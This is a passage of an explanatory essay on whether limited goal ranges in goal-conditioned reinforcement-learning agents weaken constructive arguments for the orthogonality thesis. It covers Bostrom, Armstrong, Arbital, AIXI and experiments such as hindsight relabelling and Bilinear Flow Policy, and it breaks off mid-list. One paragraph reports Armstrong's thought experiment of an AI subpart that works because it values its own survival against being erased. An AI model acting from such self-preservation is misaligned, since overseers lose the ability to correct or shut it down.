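# Whether limited goal ranges in trained agents weaken constructive arguments for orthogonality

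## The orthogonality thesis and agents that take a goal as input

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent's intelligence and its final goals, the things it pursues for their own sake, can vary independently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and gave it its usual wording, which is that an agent with "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle have "more or less any final goal". His deliberately silly examples include machines that care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating more decimals of pi, or making as many paperclips as possible. The paperclip machine became the stock example. People who worry about advanced AI use the thesis to answer the hope that a clever enough machine would arrive at decent aims simply by being clever.

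Some defenders of the orthogonality thesis argue for it in general terms. Others give a constructive argument, describing an agent built from a planner that can be given any objective. Machine-learning researchers appear to have built working examples of this design, since they now train agents that take a goal as input. However, many of these agents are competent only at goals close to the ones they were trained on. Whether that matters for the thesis depends on which version of it is meant and on what happens inside the agent when it fails.

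### Three versions of the claim

Bostrom uses "intelligence" in a narrow sense, to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his own future pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. The man would therefore choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Bostrom takes no side on whether this is irrational, because the man could still be a superb planner, which is all the thesis requires.

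Bostrom also cautions that a very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and that a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally, and he turns such caveats into explicit exclusions of two kinds of goal. The first kind is so complex that it cripples the agent, such as a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down or twenty years to consult each time. The second kind refers to the agent's own intelligence ("I want to be much less efficient!"). Armstrong then defends the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal. He does not claim that an agent could move freely from one combination of intelligence and goal to another.

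Armstrong makes the existence claim, which is that some possible highly capable agent has the goal in question. This claim implies nothing about how natural such an agent would be or how anyone would obtain one.

The no-extra-difficulty claim is bolder. It is the claim that an agent pursuing a goal is as tractable as the goal itself. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, introduces it with a thought experiment in which aliens offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of paperclips, so the article argues that an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would need no twisted or inefficient machinery either. The claim allows that some goals are intractable for any agent, such as making a cryptographic hash of the universe's quantum state come out as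 zero as often as possible.

The trainability claim is that real training procedures could produce a highly capable agent with a given goal. Bostrom explicitly declines to infer anything like this from the orthogonality thesis, writing in a footnote that the thesis does not make it practically easy to give a superintelligence some arbitrary goal, even if we already knew how to build the intelligence. Armstrong likewise separates "can exist in theory" from "we could build it", and says that his arguments make the second more likely but do not prove it. Arbital defines a similar claim, "value loadability", which holds that at least one humanly feasible way of developing advanced agents leaves the choice of goal free.

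The trainability claim is easy to confuse with a weaker one. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) glosses the orthogonality thesis roughly as the claim that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. Someone can accept this and still doubt that training could produce a capable agent for every goal.

If training can produce a capable agent with a given goal, then such an agent can exist, but the reverse doesn't follow. The no-extra-difficulty claim doesn't imply trainability either, because a simple, efficient paperclip planner might be possible even if no training method we have can produce it. Trainability also doesn't imply the no-extra-difficulty claim, since training might produce a capable agent for every goal but require more resources for some goals than for others.

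The terms "weak" and "strong" orthogonality vary in meaning across the literature. In Arbital, the weak form is the existence claim and the strong form is the no-extra-difficulty claim. Armstrong calls the existence claim "strong" and contrasts it with a softer claim that high intelligence constrains goals very little. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) use "strong" for a thesis that holds in any environment and "weak" for one that holds in at least some environment. Jessica Taylor's *The Obliqueness Thesis* starts from Arbital's definitions but reads the strong form as a claim about program length, that the code for an agent is about as long as the code for its intelligence plus the code for its goal. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) accepts "logical" orthogonality but argues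 against an "empirical" kind, the idea that arbitrary goals would plausibly survive realistic training, competition and self-modification.

In *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, Sasha Cooper complains that advocates show that a clever agent with alien aims is possible, then argue as though they had shown that it is likely, or that intelligence and motivation are statistically unrelated. Critics can make the reverse mistake. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that paperclip scenarios assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values, whereas what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This point about how minds develop bears on trainability, but it does much less to undermine the existence claim, which does not concern how such agents arise.

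### Planners and goal-conditioned policies

A planner chooses actions by predicting their consequences. Its world model takes a state s and an action a and returns the predicted next state, M(s, a). Its search procedure tries out sequences of actions in the model, its objective U scores the outcome of each sequence, and the planner carries out the sequence with the highest score. In Arbital's paperclip example, the planner would use its model to answer "How many paperclips would result from this course of action?" and its search to answer "which course of action has a high answer?"

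The design appeals to defenders of the thesis because the objective enters only at the scoring step. Replacing "number of paperclips" with "number of staples" leaves the model and the search procedure unchanged. Armstrong describes this swap for agents that maximise a utility function, a numerical score over outcomes, and remarks that the thesis is trivially true for them. He adds that many designs, including neural networks, have no such separate part to swap. The swap has limits even in theory. Arbital gives the example of AIXI-tl, a computable variant of a theoretical reward-maximiser. Its goals can only be functions of its own sensory data, so one could not easily refit it to pursue something like massive diamonds in the outside world.

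Reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves through trial, error and reward, usually produces a policy, π(a | s), which maps the current state to an action or to a probability for each action. This can be quite different from a planner. A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), also takes a goal g as input. Its appeal, as *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, is that one policy can serve many tasks that would otherwise each need their own. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (2025) traces the idea to work that Schmidhuber and Huber published in 1990 and 1991, in which extra input patterns encoded the system's next task.

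The definition does not require such a policy to predict anything. It may map state and goal directly to an action, with no world model or search.

Value functions can take a goal as input in the same way. An ordinary value function estimates how much reward an agent will collect from a given state onwards. A universal value function, V(s, g), estimates this for whichever goal g the agent has. *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation* (2026) describes this as a standard formulation and credits it to Schaul and colleagues in 2015. Suppose the agent loses one point for every step until it reaches the goal. Then V(s, g), for an agent that takes the shortest route, is minus the number of steps left, and the agent can find its way by always moving to the neighbouring state with the highest value. A common variant, Q(s, a, g), scores each action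 directly, so the agent doesn't have to predict where the action leads.

Learning any of this is hard when reward arrives only on success, because an agent that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) illustrate this with a toy task in *Hindsight Experience Replay*. The state is a row of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the agent receives a reward of −1 at every step until the row matches a target pattern. With 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, so random flips will almost never reach the target. A standard learning algorithm solved the task only up to 13 bits.

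Their remedy, hindsight relabelling, stores a failed attempt as a success at reaching the state it did reach. They compare it to a hockey player who misses the net to the right and can learn that the same shot would have scored had the net been further right. With relabelling, the same algorithm easily solved the bit puzzle up to 50 bits. Relabelling is valid because the goal affects what the agent does but not how the environment responds, so the record of what happened stays accurate whichever goal is attached to it. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) states that the method assumes each goal is either reached or not reached, and that a function maps any state to the goal it achieves.

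In the scheme that *GCHR* (2025) describes, the new labels come from states the agent reached, either a randomly chosen later state or the last state of the run. Relabelling can therefore extend training to goals that nobody specified, but only if the agent has reached them. Success on other goals depends on the network generalising what it learned. Andrychowicz and colleagues write that a powerful enough network allows an agent to learn to achieve a goal it never observed in training, while *On the Convergence and Stability* more cautiously mentions the possibility of generalising to unseen goals. A trained agent's goal range is the set of goals at which it performs competently, and its performance on goals outside the region that training covered is extrapolation.

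### A corridor of twenty cells

An agent moves along a corridor of 20 cells, numbered from left to right. At each step it moves one cell left, moves one cell right or stays where it is, and its goal is a cell number. In training, every start position and every goal lies in cells 1 to 10, and no run goes past cell 10. The last condition matters because relabelling could have stored a run that reached cell 12 as a success at 12. After training, the agent starts in cell 3 twice, once with cell 8 as its goal and once with cell 15. The four agents below are ones that this training could produce, or that an engineer could substitute for the trained agent.

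| Agent | How it picks a step | Goal: cell 8 | Goal: cell 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy with memorised routes | Looks up a stored step for each pair of position and goal, 100 entries in all | Arrives | Fails; the table has no entry for this goal |
| Policy with a learned comparison | Goes right if the goal number exceeds its position, left if it is smaller, stops if they are equal | Arrives | Arrives after 12 steps |
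| Planner with the full map | Searches a model of all 20 cells | Arrives | Arrives after 12 steps |
| Planner with a learned map | Searches a model learned from moves in cells 1 to 10 | Arrives | Fails; no route in its model ends at cell 15 |

Two of the agents reach cell 15 and two do not, and behaviour alone does not show that the two failures have different causes. Each part of the memorising policy applies to only one goal. The planner with the learned map has a working search procedure and a clear objective, but it lacks information about ten cells. If it walks once from cell 10 to cell 20 and back, with no goal or reward, and records each move in its model, it can plan a route to any of those cells. The same walk does not help the memorising policy until further training turns it into table entries, pair by pair.

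Success at cell 15 also doesn't show that an agent plans. The comparing policy succeeds there without a model of the corridor or any search, because cells 11 to 20 work the same way as cells 1 to 10. If there were a locked door between cells 12 and 13 and the key were in cell 2, the comparing policy would walk up to the door and stay there. A planner whose map included the door and the key would go back for the key first.

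The way designers encode the goal also matters. In their robot-arm experiments, Andrychowicz and colleagues gave the policy the target's position relative to the gripper, along with the gripper's absolute position. If the corridor agent similarly receives the remaining distance to the goal, and nothing else, even a memorised table works for more goals. Training covers distances from −9 to +9, so a table of those distances takes the agent to cell 15 from cell 6 or anywhere nearer, but not from cell 3, which is 12 cells away. Whether cell 15 is within the training range therefore depends on the encoding and on where the agent stands.

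All four agents accept the number 15 as a goal without any rebuilding, but for two of them this does not help them reach cell 15. The planner-plus-objective design has the same limitation in general, because a new objective changes which outcomes score well, but the knowledge of how to bring them about has to come from the model. Armstrong's exclusions do not cover this case either, since "be in cell 15" is no more complex than "be in cell 8" and does not refer to the agent's intelligence.

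It is also unclear what the failing agent's goal is. By Armstrong's informal test, an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. The memorising policy passes when its input is 8, because it reaches cell 8 from any of the ten cells it trained in. When its input is 15, it steers towards nothing in particular, so by this test it lacks the goal of reaching cell 15 rather than pursuing it badly. One could also say that the agent has a single standing aim, "go to whichever cell the input names", and that the number is only an instruction. Since the thesis is about final goals, the choice of description matters for whether the failure at cell 15 counts against it and, if so, against which of its three versions.

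## Experiments with goals outside the training range

### Goals between trained goals and goals beyond them

The corridor agent trained on goals in cells 1 to 10 and was then given cell 15. Reaching cell 15 requires extrapolation, because every training goal lies to one side of it. If the agent had instead trained on the odd-numbered cells from 1 to 19, cell 8 would also be a new goal, but a neural network could reach it by interpolation, blending its responses to cells 7 and 9.

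*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) illustrates the same distinction with a chessboard. If an agent trains only on goals in the black squares, each white square is new, but trained squares surround it. The paper uses this example to question earlier tests of in-context reinforcement learning, in which an agent adapts to a new task from recent experience without changing its weights. Those tests scattered training and test goals over the same map, so an agent could pass them by interpolating. The paper's own test puts the training goals near the centre of the map and the test goals near the edge.

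A goal can also be a new combination of familiar features. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Goal-Conditioned Policy with Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to go to a red square, a red circle and a blue square, and it could then also go to a blue circle. The agent had already encountered blue and circles in training, so this early result doesn't show how it would handle a green triangle.

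### The held-out room

Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, tested both interpolation and extrapolation. One of their networks converts the state into a list of numbers, φ(s), and another converts the goal into a list of the same length, ψ(g). To estimate a value, they multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results, an operation known as the dot product:

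V(s, g) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(g)

This form makes it possible to fill in gaps in a table of values with a row for each state and a column for each goal. If each list contains one number, and the first state has value 2 for goal A and 4 for goal B, then a second state with value 3 for goal A must have value 6 for goal B. Longer lists work the same way but allow more complicated patterns. Schaul and colleagues first find lists that reproduce the known part of the table, then train the two networks to produce those lists from descriptions of the states and goals. In a small maze, this was about ten times faster than training everything at once.

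The table has no column for a goal that never appeared in training, so value estimates for that goal depend on how the goal network represents its description. In the interpolation test, the researchers trained on a random half of the possible goals in a one-room maze, and the value estimates for the other half were good enough to be useful. The extrapolation test used a four-room maze, with training goals in three rooms and test goals in the fourth. On a scale where random movement scores 0% and the best possible behaviour scores 100%, the agent scored 24%, plus or minus 8. It had learned something about reaching goals in the fourth room, but it was still far from competent.

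The agent also had several advantages. The researchers supplied the correct values for the training goals, so it did not have to discover them by trial and error. Its training covered states in the fourth room, which was new to it only as a destination. The two networks shared their first layers, so the goal network could reuse what the state network had learned about that room. The corridor agent, which never went past cell 10, had a harder problem.

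Nine years later, in *Hierarchical Universal Value Function Approximators*, Arora (2024) also trained on goals in three of the four rooms and found that plain universal value functions did not generalise to the fourth. Arora's agent chooses between "options", routines that run for several steps before the agent chooses again. One value function scores the options and another scores the individual actions within an option. In the plain version of the second function, a single list of numbers represents the state, option and action together, while the hierarchical version uses a separate list for each. After training on 25 goals, the hierarchical agent reached three test goals in the fourth room in close to the fewest possible steps, and the plain version did much worse.

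The two results conflict less than they seem to. Arora's plain version also did badly, although better than chance, on the goals it had trained on, so its poor performance was not limited to goals in the fourth room. Arora traces the problem to the options. Each option specialises in certain rooms and can carry the agent away from the goal in others, so what the network learns about one option is a poor guide to another. Schaul and colleagues' agent did not face this difficulty because it had no options. Its 24% was also only a modest success.

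Both of Arora's agents trained on goals in the same three rooms, so the difference between them in the fourth room came from how their networks were organised. Three test goals in one small maze are weak evidence, but much larger experiments have since found the same thing.

### Learning from a fixed set of recordings

In *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) used simulated robots instead of mazes to study offline learning, in which an agent learns only from existing recordings. The main danger is that the agent overrates actions the recordings never show, because it cannot try them and find out that it was wrong. Pessimistic methods guard against this by lowering the estimated value of such actions.

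In a toy task, Yang and colleagues show that pessimism can also confine an agent to its training goals. A point moves on a plane, and the best policy is to head for the goal, wherever it is. The recordings mostly cover the upper half of a circle of radius 10, while the test goals lie all the way round that circle and another of radius 20. Given clean recordings of an expert, the pessimistic agent stayed in the upper half. Behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions, handled new goals well with clean recordings but failed with noisy ones. Weighted imitation was the most reliable. It also copies recorded actions, but gives more weight to those with high values under a learned value function.

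They then built a benchmark of 26 tasks in which an arm or hand has to reach a position or move an object to one. Nine of the tasks match the recordings and 17 do not. In one group, the recordings keep a box on the right side of the table, while the mismatched tests start the box on the left, put its target on the left, or both. The results table gives average success rates for seven of the nine methods they compared.

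| Method | Tasks that match the recordings | Tasks that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 59.5% | 21.7% |
| Cloning with relabelled goals (GCSL) | 62.3% | 28.8% |
| Pessimistic value learning (CQL+HER) | 68.7% | 46.5% |
| Weighted imitation (GoFAR) | 83.3% | 40.5% |
| Weighted imitation (WGCSL) | 88.1% | 62.1% |
| Yang and colleagues' method (GOAT) | 90.3% | 67.9% |
| GOAT with modified value learning | 91.2% | 70.9% |

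In four of the 17 mismatched tasks, the target stays on the familiar side and only the object's starting point is new. Leaving these out lowers the best average only slightly, from 70.9% to about 68%. Success varies widely between tasks. The best method moved the arm to targets on the unfamiliar side almost every time (99.9%), but its success at sliding an object fell from 77% for near targets to 25% for far ones. Reaching left instead of right takes much the same skill in a different place, whereas sliding something further probably takes a harder push than the recordings contain.

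GOAT's distinctive step is to reweight the training goals. Yang and colleagues prove that if the test goals could come from anywhere, the safest training distribution is an even one, so rare pairs of state and goal should count for more. Because rarity is hard to measure directly, they train several value functions and treat disagreement between them as a sign that a pair is rare. In practice, this gives extra weight to goals that are far from the agent's current state. Reweighting added 4.5 percentage points on the mismatched tasks, but favouring highly rated actions had already added 24.3, so most of the improvement came from copying better behaviour. Reweighting also can't supply goals that the recordings lack.

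All the methods in the table learned from the same recordings, yet their success on mismatched tasks ranged from 22% to 71%. A low score therefore doesn't show that the data was too narrow, because a better learning method might have succeeded with the same data. Yang and colleagues left for later work the question of whether network design also matters.

### The same demonstrations with a different network

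*Bilinear Flow Policy* (Jung, Sangeetha and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best current evidence on that question. Its agents learn from demonstrations to control robot arms and hands, mostly using camera images. The baseline is a flow policy, a network that turns random noise into a sequence of movements step by step and can therefore represent several good ways of doing the same thing. In each simulated setting, the researchers gave the agents between 100 and 250 demonstrations with goals in one region, then tested them on goals in another. In the cube-pushing task, the training targets lay up to 30 centimetres to one side of the centre line, and the test targets lay on the other side.

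Their network handles a new goal by picking a demonstration as an "anchor" and working from the difference between the anchor and the present situation. In the corridor, an agent with cell 15 as its goal could take cell 8 as its anchor and treat the goal as "cell 8, plus 7". It has trained on cell 8 and on differences of 7, such as the one between cells 1 and 8, so only the combination is new. This works as far as cell 19, because the furthest anchor is cell 10 and no two training goals are more than 9 cells apart.

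The network converts the anchor and the difference into two lists of numbers and combines them with a dot product, as Schaul and colleagues did with states and goals. The gap-filling argument also applies here, with anchors as the rows of the table and differences as the columns. If the table does have such a simple pattern, an agent can infer the right action for a pair it has never seen from the pairs it has seen.

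Jung and colleagues ran seven simulated settings based on five tasks. They repeated each one with exact positions from the simulator instead of camera images to see how much of the difficulty came from vision.

| Method | What its design assumes about new goals | Trained goals, camera | New goals, camera | New goals, exact positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard flow policy | Nothing specific | 91% | 30% | 43% |
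| Policy with built-in symmetry (EquiDP) | A geometric symmetry chosen by the designers | 96% | 42% | 78% |
| Bilinear transduction | Anchor and difference, with anchors matched by timing | 96% | 58% | 86% |
| Bilinear Flow Policy | Anchor and difference, with a learned choice of anchor | 97% | 79% | 96% |

The four methods perform almost equally on trained goals but very differently on new ones. Within each setting, all the methods learned from the same demonstrations, and for camera input the standard policy used the same pretrained vision network as Bilinear Flow Policy. The demonstrations contained enough information for one network to reach most of the new goals, so they alone can't explain the standard policy's failures.

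Jung and colleagues tested whether Bilinear Flow Policy did better merely because it is a simpler model that overfits less by giving both agents a more powerful underlying network, a transformer. Success on new goals rose from 59% to 69% for Bilinear Flow Policy but fell from 30% to 20% for the standard policy, even though the agents in this comparison succeeded on 94% to 99% of trained goals. For the standard policy, a smaller error on held-out data from the training region also did not reliably predict a smaller error on new goals.

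The advantage shrank on physical robots but did not disappear. In one task, a robot arm put a mug on a plate. In the other, it inserted a pipette into a test tube in a 32-hole rack, after demonstrations that used only ten of the holes. Average success on new goals was 50% for Bilinear Flow Policy, 39% for bilinear transduction and 18% for the standard policy. The researchers trained only one network per method in these tests. In the mug task, failures became more common as the plate was placed further from its training positions.

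The standard policy often failed surprisingly early, fumbling the grasp even though the mug or pipette was where it had been in the demonstrations and only the destination had changed. The robot could pick up these objects when given a familiar goal, so it did not lack the skill. The unfamiliar goal input seems to have disrupted the grasp, which should not depend on the goal.

*Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar effect for agents trained by reinforcement learning instead of by copying demonstrations. It compares a conventional network with one that has rotational symmetry built in, so that whatever the network learns about one direction carries over to others. Both were trained on goals in one quarter of a workspace and tested on the whole of it. Both got worse, but the symmetric network did better. About a quarter of the test goals presumably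 fell inside the trained region, so the scores somewhat overstate how well both agents handle goals outside it.

These experiments suggest a third explanation for limited goal ranges, besides training that was too narrow and competence that is inherently tied to its training goals. A network's architecture affects what it learns from its data, and a standard architecture can miss patterns that carry over to new goals. However, the architectures that did well contain assumptions about how one goal relates to another, such as symmetry under rotation or a simple pattern across anchors and differences. Jung and colleagues prove that small errors in training imply small errors on new goals, but the proof holds only if the task fits their assumed pattern and the differences resemble ones from training. On the harder task of stacking cubes using camera images, their method succeeded on only 48%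 of new goals. It also needs the goal as a short list of numbers, such as coordinates, and they leave goals given as images or sentences to future work.

### Familiar situations and actions in new combinations

The agents discussed so far map a state and goal directly to an action or value. A planner should avoid the problem because it can keep its world model and replace only its objective. In *AnyGoal* (2026), Nam, Mahajan and colleagues tested this by training world models on recordings of experts at four standard tasks, then using the same models to plan for eight new tasks in the same environments. In one of the original tasks, Push-T, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. In the corresponding new task, Avoid-T, it only has to move around without touching the block.

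Avoid-T should be easy for a model that has learned how the environment works. The researchers checked statistically that each position and action in the new tasks also occurred in the training data, and that only their combinations were rare. But the models did worse across several environments and designs. They still did worse when the researchers replaced the camera images with the true state of the environment, so poor vision was not the only cause.

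Nam and colleagues trace part of the problem to the experts' habits. A Push-T expert far from the block almost always moves towards it. A model trained only on such experts can predict the next position well without using the chosen action, and it may never learn what would happen if the agent moved away. In the corridor, this would be like training the model only on agents that walk to the right and then using it to predict the result of a step to the left. Even a perfect score on the training data can't rule this out, because two models may make the same predictions for every recorded case and different predictions for the others.

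Swapping the objective, the step that makes the constructive argument simple, therefore did not work cleanly with these models, even though it involved no unfamiliar places or actions. The old objective had shaped the training data and, through it, the world model. However, Nam and colleagues trained only on expert recordings, and a model trained on more varied behaviour might not have the same problem.

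### Further training and other kinds of goal

Almost all of these success rates come from agents whose weights the researchers froze before the test. The existence claim is about which agents are possible, and the trainability claim is about which agents training can produce, so it matters how easily a failing agent can learn the new goals. Schaul and colleagues continued training one of their networks on unseen goals. It performed well after about 1,000 samples, whereas a new network with the same design needed about 100,000. What the first network had already learned evidently helped with the new goals, even where it was not enough to reach them without further training.

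Yang and colleagues ran a similar test on robot pushing and lifting. They trained agents only on recordings in which the object and its target were on the right, then let them practise with objects and targets on both sides. Most agents learned faster than one trained from scratch, and those trained with GOAT learned fastest. Agents first trained with relabelled cloning gained almost nothing from it, and pessimistic agents also improved slowly. An agent's head start on a new goal therefore depends on how it learned the old ones, and its success rate without further training doesn't measure this. Unlike studies of narrow training, none of these experiments steadily widened the range of training goals while keeping everything else the same.

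The goals are also much alike. Apart from a few tasks such as Avoid-T, nearly all are a position or orientation for an object or the agent itself. Moving the target changes where the agent must go, but it rarely calls for a new kind of skill. Bostrom's machines have different kinds of goals, such as counting sand or making paperclips, and an agent's success or failure at putting a mug on any plate in the room doesn't show whether it could learn those. The robots and maze agents are also narrow specialists, many of which learned from a couple of hundred demonstrations, whereas the orthogonality thesis is mainly of interest for agents with a great deal of general intelligence.

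## The view that the thesis survives because one possible design is enough

A defender of the orthogonality thesis can accept all these experimental results and still deny that they count against it. On this view, the existence claim is only that, for each goal, some capable agent with that goal is possible. A robot that fumbles a mug because the plate has moved is one design that learned in one way, and its failure doesn't show that other possible designs would fail.

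### One agent for each goal or one agent for every goal

The defence turns on the order of the phrases "for every" and "there is". Let C(A, g) mean that agent A is capable of pursuing goal g. Two claims are then easy to confuse:

- ∀g ∃A C(A, g): for every goal, there is some agent capable of pursuing it.
- ∃A ∀g C(A, g): there is one agent capable of pursuing every goal.

If one agent could pursue every goal, both claims would be true, but every goal could have a capable agent even if no single agent were capable at all of them. In the corridor, the memorising policy that trained on cells 1 to 10 fails when its goal is cell 15. An engineer could repeat the training with every start position and goal in cells 11 to 20. The new agent would also have a table of 100 entries, and it would reach cell 15 from any of its ten cells, as the old agent reaches cell 8 from any of cells 1 to 10. Every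 cell would then have an agent that can reach it, though neither agent could reach the other's cells.

The old agent's failure therefore counts only against the idea that a single agent can pursue every goal. It doesn't refute that idea, since the policy that compares two numbers can reach all 20 cells.

The usual wording of the thesis allows a different agent for each goal. Bostrom describes a graph with intelligence on one axis and motivation on the other, where each point is a different possible agent. Arbital states the thesis as "there exists at least one possible agent such that…", applied to the whole space of designs. It adds that the thesis need not hold for every architecture or way of building agents. This caveat allows for a standard flow policy that fails at most new goals.

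Such failures can still look like counterexamples, because Bostrom also writes that intelligent search for plans can work "in the service of any goal", which suggests a single search procedure that many goals could share. The planner with a replaceable objective gives the same impression, since only its objective changes.

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as intelligence. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* includes an agent's knowledge and heuristics as well as its reasoning abilities. On that definition, the two corridor agents differ in intelligence because they know different halves of the corridor, but they have the same level of it. Bostrom's wording mentions only the level, so the existence claim survives, but without the appealing idea that the same intelligence could go with any goal.

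### Final goals and instructions

When a researcher gives a robot the position of a plate, the robot receives an instruction, and whatever it pursues for its own sake, if anything, stays the same from one instruction to the next. If it fails to put a mug on the plate, it lacks a skill, but that doesn't mean that no skilled agent could want the mug there as a final goal. Similarly, someone who can't play the violin will fail to perform a concerto, but we can't infer from this whether a skilled violinist could want to perform it more than anything else.

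This distinction also counts against defenders who cite goal-conditioned agents as examples of the thesis. An agent that reached all 20 cells on request would still have only one final goal if its standing aim were "go to whichever cell the input names", so it would be a single point on Bostrom's graph.

Armstrong offers a way to turn instructions into final goals. A person with a gun to their head will work hard at whatever the gunman demands, and the gun does not make them less intelligent. Armstrong imagines one AI that contains both the gunman and the victim. The gunman part measures progress towards a goal and punishes or erases the rest if progress is poor. The rest does the work because it values its own survival. The gunman part needn't be clever, because it only has to check whether its goal is being met. Armstrong makes the same point with a corporation that pays an employee, where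 the "money" could be an internal reward.

However, the gun doesn't give anyone new abilities either. If the victim is the memorising policy and the gunman demands cell 15, the combined system has the goal of reaching cell 15 but can't reach it. Armstrong's method can turn each goal in an agent's goal range into the final goal of some capable agent, but it can't widen the range. Limited goal ranges therefore restrict what this method can establish, but they don't affect other arguments for the existence claim.

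A highly intelligent agent needs a wide goal range even if it has only one final goal. Armstrong defines an AI as an algorithm that can achieve goals "in varied and general situations", which rules out an agent that can only reach cell 15. A paperclip maker would have to pursue many other goals along the way, such as finding metal and building machines. Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* describes an agent that moves a controller upward to lay rails for a cart of titanium, which it needs to build interstellar probes that will find matter for paperclips.

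The article responds to the objection that an agent that wanted resources for their own sake would always be better at getting them than one that wanted them for paperclips. It argues that nearly all the thinking goes into intermediate steps, such as how to build a probe, which hardly depend on the final goal. An agent that can keep track of a long chain of subgoals could therefore add one more goal at the end with little extra effort. Even if the extra checking took 5% more computation, a competent agent could handle it. This is a good argument about agents that already have broad skills, but it doesn't show whether training an agent towards one goal would give it those skills.

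### AIXI and the free choice of objective

The existence claim needs positive support as well as a reply to objections. One general argument is that the space of possible minds is so vast that some mind must want paperclips. Arbital concedes that, to a sceptic, this is an equally good argument for minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5. Constructive arguments avoid this problem because people can describe effective agents whose goals can be chosen freely, but no one has a design for an otherwise effective agent whose answer to 2 + 2 can be chosen freely.

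The best-known example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that computer scientist Marcus Hutter first described in 2000. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. AIXI repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It doesn't know how its environment works, so it considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. Each environment ν starts with a weight of 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. The starting weight is about one in a thousand if that program is 10 bits long, and about one in a million if it is 20 bits long. As observations arrive, AIXI shifts weight towards the environments that predicted them.

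AIXI then acts on the policy π that makes this sum as large as possible:

Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν, u)

Here u is the utility function, which scores everything that happens to the agent, and V(π, ν, u) is the score that policy π can expect in environment ν. The objective enters only through u, which *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) lists as a separate part of the agent, alongside its prior probabilities and its sets of possible actions and observations. Changing u gives an agent that pursues a different objective just as thoroughly.

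In standard AIXI, u is the total reward the agent receives from outside. Armstrong extends this to arbitrary goals by pairing any measurable goal with a reward signal that the agent receives when it achieves the goal. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, don't need a reward signal. They prove that an optimal policy exists for any continuous utility function over the agent's history of actions and observations. "Continuous" means, roughly, that events far enough in the future make almost no difference to the utility.

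Without some such condition, there may be no best policy. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, an agent that first takes a certain action at step t scores 1 − 1/t. It can always score higher by waiting one more step, but it scores zero if it never takes the action.

De Blanc (2009) found another limit in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*. If a utility function has no upper bound, the expected utility of every policy is undefined, at least under a set of assumptions, one of which de Blanc admits may not be plausible. Counting paperclips without limit gives an unbounded function of this kind. A designer could avoid both problems by capping the count at each step and giving less and less weight to later paperclips. These limits rule out some precisely stated objectives, but "more or less any goal" easily allows for such exceptions.

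A more serious restriction is that u scores the agent's history, not the world. This makes it hard to aim AIXI-tl at diamonds. As Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* explains, AIXI's hypotheses are programs that turn its actions into its sensory inputs, and no part of such a program has to correspond to diamonds in a way a designer could recognise. A utility function over observations could reward the sight of diamonds, but a faked camera feed would earn the same score. Wyeth and Hutter allow a much wider choice of objectives, but their version also scores only actions and observations. AIXI is therefore a better example for goals about an agent's experiences than for goals about the world.

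Armstrong also overstates AIXI's optimality when he calls it "the theoretically best agent there is", up to a finite constant. As Genewein and colleagues explain, no agent has a higher average reward across all computable environments with these weights, but other agents can do better in particular environments. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure program length. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) gives examples of languages that make AIXI misbehave drastically. It also proves that AIXI can score close to the minimum on a measure of intelligence whose weights come from a different language than AIXI's own.

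This can give even AIXI a limited goal range. Suppose that an AIXI-like agent in the corridor wants to be as near as possible to cell 15 at every step, but its starting weights make it nearly certain that stepping into cell 11 would end the run. It will stop at cell 10 and never find out that it was wrong. The same agent would do perfectly if it wanted to be near cell 8. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that building in extra exploration eases this kind of problem. Without it, AIXI better supports the claim that each goal has a capable agent, given suitable starting weights, than the claim that one agent could manage every goal.

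### From impossible agents to possible ones

No computer could run AIXI, because it is incomputable. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that agents like AIXI stand outside their environment and have to be larger than it, whereas any real agent is a small part of the world it acts in. Armstrong accepts that AIXI is impossible in practice, but imagines an AIXI-like super-agent with goal G that tries to design an agent that could exist in our world and would serve G. If it succeeds, the agent it designs is possible even though the super-agent is not.

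The thought experiment doesn't show that the super-agent would succeed. To make failure seem unlikely, Armstrong lists seven things that someone who denies the thesis for a goal G has to accept:

1. No efficient real-world algorithm can have goal G.
2. A designer with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to produce one.
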